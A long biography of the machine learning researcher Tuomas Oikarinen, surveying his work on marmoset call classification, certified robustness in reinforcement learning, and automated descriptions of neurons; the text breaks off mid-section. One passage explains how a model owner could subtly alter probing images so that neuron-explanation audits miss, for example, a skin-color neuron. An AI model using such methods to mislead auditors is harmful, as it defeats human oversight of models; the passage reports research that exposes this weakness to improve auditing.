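# Tuomas Oikarinen: a professional biography

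## Education, research at MIT and the move to UC San Diego

Tuomas Oikarinen is a machine learning researcher who develops methods for understanding what neural networks compute. The most recent dated record of Oikarinen's affiliation, the *Tuomas P. Oikarinen* entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the University of California San Diego and was last updated on February 10, 2026. Oikarinen's home page, where the newest item is dated October 27, 2023, lists the position as PhD student under Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, who leads the university's Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab. Oikarinen's stated aim there is to find scalable ways to understand deep learning and use them to make neural networks safer and more reliable. Oikarinen's best-known projects are CLIP-Dissect, which automatically describes individual neurons, and Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models, which make predictions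 through concepts that people can name.

Oikarinen's earliest papers, from the undergraduate years, concern monkey calls and landslides. Oikarinen then worked on robustness, which is a model's ability to keep behaving well when its input changes slightly. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a faint shift in the brightness of some pixels, chosen to make a model fail. As a doctoral student, Oikarinen turned to interpretability, which is research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A neuron is one unit of such a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

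### Education

Oikarinen studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from September 2017 to June 2021. MIT's *Online Celebration Program* for the June 4, 2021, commencement lists Tuomas P. Oikarinen as receiving a Bachelor of Science in Computer Science and Engineering, with a second major under the course code XXIV-1 and a minor in mathematics. Oikarinen's *CV* gives the second major as philosophy and the grade average as 5.0 out of 5.0. It also lists a bronze medal from the 2015 International Physics Olympiad and a silver from 2016.

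Oikarinen was a data science intern at Vectra AI, a cybersecurity company, in the summers of 2019 and 2020, and an undergraduate researcher in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science from September 2019 to May 2021. By then Oikarinen had a first-author paper in an acoustics journal.

### Marmosets, landslides and human poses

That paper came out of MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research in March 2019, during Oikarinen's second year. Neuroscientists study the common marmoset, a small and very vocal monkey, partly because marmosets take turns when they call, much as people do in conversation. Researchers studying these exchanges need to know when each call happened, what type it was and which animal made it, which is slow to work out by hand from many hours of noisy recordings. In *Deep convolutional network for animal sound classification and source attribution*,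 Oikarinen, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to identify both the type of call and the animal that made it. Their co-authors included the neuroscientists Robert Desimone, Rogier Landman and Guoping Feng.

The method requires two simultaneous recordings. The marmosets lived in pairs, with other cages nearby, and each animal in a pair wore a recorder. When one calls, its recorder picks up a stronger and clearer signal than its partner's. A call from a distant cage is about equally weak on both recorders. The difference between the two recordings therefore indicates who called.

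The network receives each stream as a spectrogram, an image of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to pick up local patterns. Each stream passes through four modules, each with two convolutional layers followed by a step that shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The network then combines the results from the two streams to produce its answer. It processes half a second of sound at a time and moves forward in steps of 150 milliseconds. The possible labels cover eight types of call, including the trill, the phee and the twitter, plus "noise" for stretches without a call, so a run of labels also indicates roughly where a call begins and ends. Training a single network on all these tasks gave better results than training a separate system for each.

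Later researchers have used the design as a baseline. In *Learning Marmoset Vocal Patterns with a Masked Autoencoder for Robust Call Segmentation*, Wu, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) compared the best 2019 system with a convolutional network of the same design that they trained themselves, and with two versions of a Transformer, a newer kind of network that can relate distant parts of its input to one another. They pretrained one Transformer on unlabelled recordings by hiding parts of the spectrograms and having the network reconstruct them. The results on their test recordings were as follows.

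| System | Call accuracy | Caller accuracy | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 system | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.018 |
| Same architecture, trained anew | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.018 |
| Transformer | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.015 |
| Pretrained Transformer | 0.781 | 0.812 | 0.017 |

The pretrained Transformer beats the 2019 system by about six percentage points on calls and seven on callers. More than half of that gain comes from Wu and colleagues retraining the old architecture, and replacing it with a Transformer adds nothing. The rest comes from pretraining on images and about 640 hours of recordings of a marmoset family. The 2019 system was therefore limited more by a lack of data than by its design. No system did well at finding the exact edges of calls. The boundary score, which runs from 0 to 1, counts a call as found only if its start and end both fall within 100 milliseconds of the human annotation.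 All four rows are based on one pair of test animals and a little over two hours of sound, so small differences between them mean little.

Oikarinen worked on two further projects in these years that applied neural networks to other fields. One was a 2019 conference paper, led by Silvia Liberata Ullo of the University of Sannio in Italy, that used convolutional networks to assess landslide hazards from images taken by Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. Oikarinen was third author, after Maximillian Langenkamp, another MIT computer science student.

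The internships at Vectra AI led to GraphMDN, a paper Oikarinen wrote with Daniel Hannah and Sohrob Kazerounian of that company and presented at a neural networks conference in 2021. It addresses inverse problems, which require working back from an observation to its cause when several causes may fit equally well. Oikarinen and his coauthors tested their method on estimating human poses, where a flat photograph can match more than one arrangement of the limbs in three dimensions. A network that gives one answer tends to average the possibilities, which may produce a pose nobody could hold. GraphMDN instead outputs several candidate answers, each with a probability, and represents the body as a graph of joints and the connections between them.

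### RADIAL-RL

Oikarinen's main undergraduate project concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its neural network to increase the total reward. Researchers had already shown that attackers can mislead such agents with adversarial perturbations, which change what the agent observes but not the game or robot itself. A single bad action can put the agent in a worse position for its next decision, so the damage may build up over time.

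Oikarinen worked on the problem with Weng and Luca Daniel, an MIT professor of electrical engineering who had supervised Weng's doctorate. They started from Weng's doctoral work, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (Weng, 2020), which presented several ways to measure robustness, including Fast-Lin and CROWN, two algorithms that certify it. Certifying a network's answer means proving that no perturbation up to a given size can change it. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attack may exist. RADIAL-RL, short for "robust adversarial loss", uses this kind of calculation in training, so that the agent learns to behave in ways that are easier to certify.

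The calculation assumes that the attacker can raise or lower each number in the observation by at most a fixed amount, usually written ε, so every input lies in a known interval. Interval bound propagation carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time. For example, a neuron might multiply its first input by 2 and its second by −1, then add the results. If the inputs are 1.0 and 0.5, it outputs 1.5. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the output can move by up to 2 × 0.1 plus 1 × 0.1, or 0.3, so it lies between 1.2 and 1.8. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, and the method does the same to both ends of the interval. The last layer gives a lower and an upper bound for each output that hold for every permitted perturbation. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

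The method is fast, but it assumes that every neuron can take its worst value independently of the others, and one perturbation can rarely push all of them to their extremes at once. As a result, the calculated range of an output is often wider than the true one, and the gap tends to grow with more layers.

A deep Q-network gives the simplest example of how the bounds enter the training. The network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 3.0 and 2.0, and a perturbation can move each by up to 0.7. The better action could fall to 2.3 and the worse one could rise to 2.7. These intervals overlap, so an attacker might be able to change the agent's choice. This is not certain, because the bounds may be loose and there may be no single perturbation that achieves both shifts. If each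 estimate could move by at most 0.4, the better action could fall only to 2.6 and the worse one could rise only to 2.4. The intervals would then not overlap, so no perturbation within the limit could change the choice.

RADIAL-RL adds a penalty for such overlaps to the ordinary training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For an action the agent took and an alternative with a lower estimate, the penalty is

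gap × max(0, upper bound of the alternative − lower bound of the action taken + margin)

where the gap is the difference between the two ordinary estimates and the margin is half of that gap. In the example the gap is 1.0 and the margin 0.5, so the penalty is 1.0 × (2.7 − 2.3 + 0.5), or 0.9. Because of the margin, training continues to push the intervals apart after they have stopped overlapping. Here the penalty reaches zero only once the uncertainty of each estimate has shrunk to 0.25.

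Multiplying by the gap focuses training on serious mistakes. An attacker gains little by swapping two actions of almost equal value, and forcing their intervals apart would waste effort or distort the estimates. But even a small overlap is dangerous when one action wins the game and the other loses it. The ordinary loss stays in the sum because an agent could otherwise become robust but useless, for example by ignoring its observations.

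The authors also applied the framework to two other training algorithms, A3C and PPO. Their networks output a policy, which gives the probability of each action, instead of estimated values. For these algorithms, the authors used the bounds to calculate how high the ordinary training loss could become under any permitted perturbation, and trained the networks to reduce that worst-case loss.

To evaluate the trained agents, Oikarinen and co-authors needed a measure that did not depend on one particular attack. One existing measure counted the share of moments at which no perturbation could change the agent's action. It weighted all moments equally, although in many games a few decisions determine the result and most hardly matter. The true worst case is the lowest total reward that any sequence of attacks could cause, but finding it requires following every branch of possible actions, and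 the number of branches grows very quickly as the game goes on.

Their substitute, the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, follows a single branch. At each step it uses the bounds to list every action that a perturbation might make the agent choose, takes the one with the lowest estimated value, and continues the game from there. In the example above, with an uncertainty of 0.7, both actions are on the list and the measure takes the one worth 2.0. The score is the sum of the rewards along the way. This estimate can be too pessimistic, because loose bounds can put actions on the list that no attacker could bring about, or too optimistic, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst result later. They found it a good approximation of the true worst case where they could compute both.

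They ran their experiments on three standard sets of tasks. They trained deep Q-networks and A3C agents on Atari games, where the agent sees the screen. They used PPO on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent moves the joints of a simulated body, and on ProcGen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically, which let them check whether robustness carried over to levels the agent had never played. Ordinary Atari agents could lose most of their score when an attacker changed each pixel by one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Across the three sets, agents trained with RADIAL-RL generally kept more of their reward under attack than those trained with earlier methods. In the *CV*, Oikarinen says the training was about five times faster than previous approaches, with no loss of performance when there was no attack.

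These results are from 2021, for networks that are tiny by present standards. The guarantees also cover only attacks that change each pixel by at most ε. An attacker who adds an object to the scene or rotates the image may change some pixels by far more, and the bounds then give no protection.

### The move to UC San Diego

The two versions of the RADIAL-RL paper date from before and after Oikarinen's move to California. dblp lists the first, from 2020, under Oikarinen, Weng and Daniel. Oikarinen was then an undergraduate, and Weng was finishing the doctorate at MIT. The second version appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It adds Wang Zhang and Alexandre Megretski, both of MIT, as authors and places Oikarinen and Weng at UC San Diego. Weng is now the last author, which usually indicates the senior author in this field.

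According to UC San Diego's *Lily Weng* page, Weng earned a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2013, both in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, and the MIT doctorate in 2020. According to a biography titled *Dr. Lily Weng*, Weng spent a year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab before moving to San Diego and also interned at Google DeepMind, IBM Research and Mitsubishi Electric. On an older home page, Weng announced a new assistant professorship in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, with an affiliation to the computer science department, and invited students with strong backgrounds in machine learning and mathematics to get in touch. UC San Diego has since reported that Weng received Intel's Rising Star Faculty Award for research on trustworthy machine learning, including robustness and interpretability.

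Oikarinen began the doctorate in computer science and engineering in September 2021, three months after the MIT commencement. Weng is a co-author of every paper that dblp lists for Oikarinen from 2022 to 2025, except two versions of a protein design project. In the summer of 2022, Oikarinen developed Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models during a research internship with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where Weng had worked two years earlier.

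At San Diego, Oikarinen's main research question changed to what individual neurons in a network respond to. RADIAL-RL does not require this information, because it uses the values inside a network only to calculate a bound on the network's output. In April 2022, in the first year of the doctorate, Oikarinen and Weng released the first version of CLIP-Dissect.

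## Describing what single neurons respond to

A neuron description is a short statement of which inputs activate a neuron. People can write one by looking through the images that activate the neuron most, but even ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has thousands of neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the work. They built a dataset called Broden, in which each pixel is labeled with the concepts it shows. A concept is a property people can name, such as an object, a material or a color. For each neuron, they marked the areas of these images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared those areas with the areas labeled with each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. If it exceeded 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector of that concept.

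A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported that single neurons are more interpretable than one would expect if they were an arbitrary way of dividing up the network's activity, which is a reason to study them individually. But Network Dissection could find only concepts that someone had already labeled pixel by pixel, and each new concept required more of this labeling. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) replaced the labels with CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that scores how well a text matches an image.

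### The CLIP-Dissect algorithm

The user supplies a network, a list of candidate concepts and a probing dataset, which is the set of images used to record each neuron's activations. The images need no labels, and the concepts can come from any text. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The method then has three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image against every concept.
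2. The network processes the same images, and the program records each neuron's activation on each one. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means one filter. A filter outputs a grid of numbers for each image, so the program takes their average.
3. For each neuron, the program picks the concept whose CLIP scores best match the activations.

The result depends heavily on how the third step measures a match. The measure that worked best, SoftWPMI, scores concept t for neuron k as

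score(t, k) = log F(t, k) − λ log A(t)

F(t, k) = the product, over all images x, of 1 + b(x) × (p(t|x) − 1)

Here p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP gives to t as the label for image x, out of all the concepts on the list. The weight b(x) is the assumed chance that x belongs to the set of images the neuron represents. Oikarinen and Weng set it to 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, lowered it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and used 0 for all others. An image with a weight of 0 multiplies the product by 1, so it has no effect. A(t) is the average of F(t, k) over all neurons in the layer, and λ was 1 in the experiments.

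Suppose the list contains only "stripes" and "zebra", and there are three images. The numbers below are invented, and the weights are smaller than the real ones to simplify the arithmetic.

| Image | Activation | b(x) | p(stripes given x) | p(zebra given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Striped shirt | 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Brown horse | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For "stripes", the zebra photo contributes 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 − 1), or 0.46. The shirt contributes 0.92 and the horse 1, so F is about 0.42. For "zebra", the three factors are 0.64, 0.28 and 1, so F is about 0.18. If the averages for the layer are 0.30 for "stripes" and 0.20 for "zebra", the final scores are about 0.34 and −0.11, so the neuron gets the label "stripes".

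Subtracting the average favors concepts that fit this neuron better than they fit its neighbors. If the average for "stripes" across the whole layer were 0.60, its score would drop to about −0.35 and "zebra" would win. The choice of images matters too, since "zebra" would also have won without the image of the shirt. Oikarinen and Weng reported a similar mistake, where CLIP-Dissect labeled a neuron in an early layer "zebra" when it probably just responds to stripes.

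### Tests and limits

Nobody knows the role of a neuron in the middle of a network, so Oikarinen and Weng first tested the method on the final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the class names as the concept list and ImageNet photographs as the probing dataset, CLIP-Dissect gave 95.0% of the neurons exactly the right name. When they replaced SoftWPMI with cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, the figure was 15.9%. They suggest that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

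Accuracy fell to 46.2% when the probing images came from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Although CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, the method still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP also rated these as the most heron-like images available.

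CLIP-Dissect also beat Network Dissection on a scene classifier, by 58.1% to 43.8%, although only Network Dissection used the human labels. CLIP-Dissect described five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware, and MILAN, which trains a model to imitate human descriptions, took about 55 minutes.

The 95% result comes from an easy case, because training pushes each final-layer neuron to match one class and the right name was always on the list. For 500 randomly chosen neurons in earlier layers, two evaluators judged whether the description fitted the ten images that activated the neuron most, giving an average score of 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. Crowdsourced raters gave the descriptions 3.57 out of 5, but they also gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so their ratings are only a rough measure. Oikarinen and Weng estimated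 that 20% to 30% of the neurons have no simple explanation.

They also listed three limits of the method. Averaging a filter's grid discards information about where in the image it was active, which makes low-level patterns harder to identify. For instance, CLIP-Dissect missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, so it may fail on specialized material such as astronomical images. Finally, a single word cannot describe a neuron that responds to different things at different levels of activation.

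Two later projects, led by students with Oikarinen as a co-author, worked on these limits. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) used the position of a neuron's activations to mask images and highlight the regions that matter to it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) described neurons in free text instead of single words. Its method, Describe-and-Dissect, has one model caption the images that activate a neuron most, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws pictures of each candidate, and the method picks the final description mainly by how strongly those pictures activate the neuron. Crowdsourced raters, who again saw only the ten images with the highest activations, compared four methods on ResNet-50. They chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the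 best 51% of the time, against 23% for CLIP-Dissect.

### Simpler prompts for language-model neurons

Oikarinen also studied neurons in language models with Justin Lee, his joint first author, who was then at a San Diego-area high school. They built on a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons of the kind studied. For each neuron, the OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts that activated it most strongly, with its activation written next to every token, or piece of a word. This made the prompts long and hard to read.

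In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues tried four simpler prompt formats. The best, called Summary, gives the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens that strongly activated the neuron. It shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959, cutting prompt costs by more than half.

They scored each description by simulation. A second model reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Five of the authors also rated descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced them.

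| Model writing the description | Prompt | Simulation score, random neurons | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0.096 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 0.125 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 0.121 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 0.124 | 4.40 |

The new format clearly helped GPT-3.5, bringing it close to GPT-4 on both measures. With GPT-4, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant, so the main benefit was lower cost. Adding the activation values back in a compact form made GPT-3.5's descriptions worse than those from the Summary prompt. The human ratings cover only neurons that OpenAI's method had already described fairly well. On random neurons, even the best descriptions predicted very little, with a correlation of about 0.12.

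### Linear Explanations

CLIP-Dissect and the OpenAI method both use only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They set one ResNet-50 neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of prediction error) on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

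| Images, from highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (the 100 images CLIP-Dissect uses) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters over seven times as much as an average image, but these images are so rare that most of the effect comes from the others. In a separate study of corrupted descriptions, Oikarinen and others found that descriptions based only on the top images are also easy to manipulate.

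Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation on x = w₁ × P(c₁|x) + w₂ × P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x. One neuron's explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For an image that almost certainly shows skis, with a probability of 0.9, and none of the other concepts, the predicted activation is 2.60 × 0.9, or 2.34. The same neuron also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations, which earlier methods missed because its top images all concern snow.

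The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. SigLIP scores each concept separately, which suits images that show several things at once. The program first fits weights for all the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. It then builds the final explanation one concept at a time, stopping at ten concepts or when no candidate raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02. With SigLIP, the explanations for ResNet-50's last hidden layer contain 4.7 concepts on average.

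To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation to images. A different SigLIP model predicted the activations for 10,000 images not used in the fitting. On ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.38, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Longer explanations have an advantage on this test, but length doesn't fully explain the gap. On ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images, the explanations averaged only 1.8 concepts and still doubled CLIP-Dissect's score. Using related models to write and test the explanations also helped somewhat. With a CLIP model as the tester, the ResNet-50 score was 0.30, against 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect.

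A harder test replaced the neuron's real activation with the predicted one inside the network and measured how much the loss changed. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. Linear Explanations, the new method, scored 0.07, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect, but still captured very little of what the neuron contributed. Better explanations or better simulators might help, but Oikarinen and Weng believed that much of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves, many of which have no simple explanation.

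### The debate over single neurons

Many researchers had reached a similar conclusion. Under a common theory called superposition, a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. On this view, one should first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity into cleaner units. Oikarinen and Weng called this approach promising and noted that their method could describe those units too.

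In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project on which Lee and Oikarinen built. That project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that start by responding to one thing and extend to related things during training. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

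The clearest conflict with *Linear Explanations* is over weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, reported that neurons in another Qwen model exert most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activation range. In ResNet-50, the top 10% of images accounted for less than a third of a neuron's influence. Both findings can be true, because one network is a language model from 2026 and the other is an image classifier from the mid-2010s. But the ResNet-50 result does not show that descriptions of strong activations are inadequate for current language models.

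The two sides also disagree about why descriptions fail. Oikarinen and Weng attributed the failures mainly to the neurons themselves, while Cammarata attributes them to weak tools and flaws in older network designs. Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that ResNet-50's low scores may partly reflect its design, though its neurons are still just as hard to describe.

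The views are compatible on other points. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on how much one counts weak activations, which tend to bring in related things. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages. A weighted sum can express this by giving the Titanic a large weight and other voyages smaller ones. The neuron for snow and dogs could be a similar case, since dogs pull sleds, although Oikarinen and Weng describe its roles as distinct. Tigges and colleagues also agree that some neurons have unrelated roles. Activations simulated from their descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. That is far above the 0.07 for Linear Explanations, but it covers only strong activations, while Oikarinen and Weng tested the full range.

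Other work on language models mostly supports Cammarata. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. The 90% estimate still lacks an independent test. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, plans one and has so far measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 per token to 286,000, so larger models have many more neurons to interpret, even if each one is simple.

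In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when it activates does not mention "John". Oikarinen's methods also describe neurons by what activates them, so they could miss a role like this one.

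## Testing whether neuron descriptions are right

All the methods in the previous section need a probing dataset, which the person running them may get from someone else. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, give the example of an auditor who checks a company's image classifier for neurons that respond to skin color. If the company supplies the probing images, it could alter them slightly so that the descriptions of those neurons don't mention skin color, without changing the network.

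### Corrupting the probing dataset

The study, led by Divyansh Srivastava, tested Network Dissection and MILAN. It first added barely visible random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, here a scene classifier, this noise changed more than 28% of MILAN's descriptions and about 6% of Network Dissection's. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures rose to 42% and 18%. Descriptions of neurons in earlier layers changed less. The MILAN figures are less exact because MILAN writes free text, and two wordings can mean the same thing. Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic similarity score to decide which descriptions had changed, with a cutoff they chose after reading 500 pairs.

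They then designed the changes using the kind of adversarial perturbation that RADIAL-RL defends against. To make a neuron for buses look like a neuron for beds, their program adjusts the pixels so that areas showing buses activate the neuron less and areas showing beds activate it more. For one neuron, altering 2,532 of the 63,296 images in Broden by at most 3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale changed Network Dissection's label from "bus" to "bed".

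They could alter Network Dissection's labels for more than 80% of the neurons they tested in higher layers, using up to 4 steps and changing less than 10% of the images. Forcing a particular new label was harder and, even with 6 steps, worked for 57% of neurons in the last layer of VGG16 and 32% in that of ResNet-50. The attacker needs access to the network to calculate the changes, but a company auditing its own model would have it. Checking the model's accuracy on the altered images may not expose the attack, since accuracy fell by less than 2% when they made MILAN describe the bus neuron as a bed neuron.

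### One framework for many tests

A description can also be stable and wrong. Researchers had many ways to measure whether one was right, and often chose among them without giving a reason. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Each test compares two lists of numbers, one with the neuron's activation on every input and the other with how far the concept is present in every input. The tests differ in four components:

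- the metric, or formula that compares the two lists
- the source of the concept labels, such as human raters, an existing dataset or another model
- the level of detail, such as whole images, pixels or tokens
- the probing dataset, which should not include the inputs used to write the description.

The paper concentrates on the metric. Two basic ones are recall, the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision, the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. The F1 score combines them:

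F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 100 show dogs and 900 show other animals, and a neuron fires on exactly the 100 dog images. The table compares the right description of this neuron with one that is too broad and one that covers only half the dogs.

| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
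| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.910 |
| Half the dogs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.995 |

The description "animal" gets perfect recall, and the one that misses half the dogs gets perfect precision, so either metric alone can give a wrong description a perfect score. Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron's activation matches the concept's presence, stays high for both wrong descriptions because most images contain no animal and don't activate the neuron.

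### The two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests of the metrics themselves. Both start with the labels for a concept that fits the neuron well. The Missing Labels Test removes about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, with every metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

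They ran the tests on vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The results for real neurons included the following.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
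| Overlap (IoU) | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

IoU is the overlap score from Network Dissection. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over all possible cutoffs for the concept score. AUC is the chance that an input that activates the neuron has a higher concept score than one that doesn't. The mean activation difference compares the neuron's average activation on inputs with and without the concept.

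Most failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron fires on one image in 10,000, doubling the positive labels adds one mistake per 10,000 images, so accuracy falls by only 0.0001. All the metrics except recall pass the Extra Labels Test when the simulated neuron fires on at least 10% of inputs, but many interesting neurons fire far less often.

These results weaken some of the evidence for earlier methods, including Oikarinen's own. The human ratings for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect covered only the images that activated each neuron most, so they measured something close to recall. The OpenAI project on language-model neurons used top-and-random sampling, which draws half the text excerpts from those that activate the neuron most. Correlation fails with this kind of sample, though it passes with a uniform one. Tests that generate new images from a description have the opposite bias.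 They usually treat every other image as lacking the concept, so some images that show it aren't labeled as showing it.

The researchers also compared the metrics on neurons with known roles, mostly in final layers. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.81. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing a sanity check, so this comparison separates the metrics less sharply than the sanity check does.

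Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using the five metrics that pass both checks and not relying alone on any metric that fails either one. Passing does not prove that a metric is good. They also have a reservation about cosine similarity, which changes a great deal when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations.

### Cheaper and better human ratings

Recall remains popular partly because it is cheap to measure, since raters need to see only the images that activate the neuron most. Correlation requires a label for every image, so testing one description on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 with three raters per image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate the correlation from far fewer ratings. They published a revised version at a computer vision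 conference as *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng, 2026).

Raters in the new study see a description with 15 images and select each image that shows the concept. The images come from the neuron's whole range of activations, and the researchers compare the raters' selections with those activations. Previously, raters judged a description against the images that activated the neuron most, taken as a set.

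If only one image in 1,000 shows a concept, a random sample of 180 images will usually contain none that do. The researchers therefore use SigLIP, the image-text model from Linear Explanations, to estimate which images show the concept. They are more likely to pick an image if its estimate and the neuron's activation on it suggest that it contributes a lot to the correlation. They then correct for the uneven sampling, a step that top-and-random sampling omits. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts a tenth as much.

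Raters also make mistakes, 23% of the time by the researchers' estimate. The researchers use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with an initial estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. Suppose that estimate is 5% and two of three raters say they see the concept. A majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 15%. With an initial estimate of 90% from SigLIP, the same ratings would give 97%.

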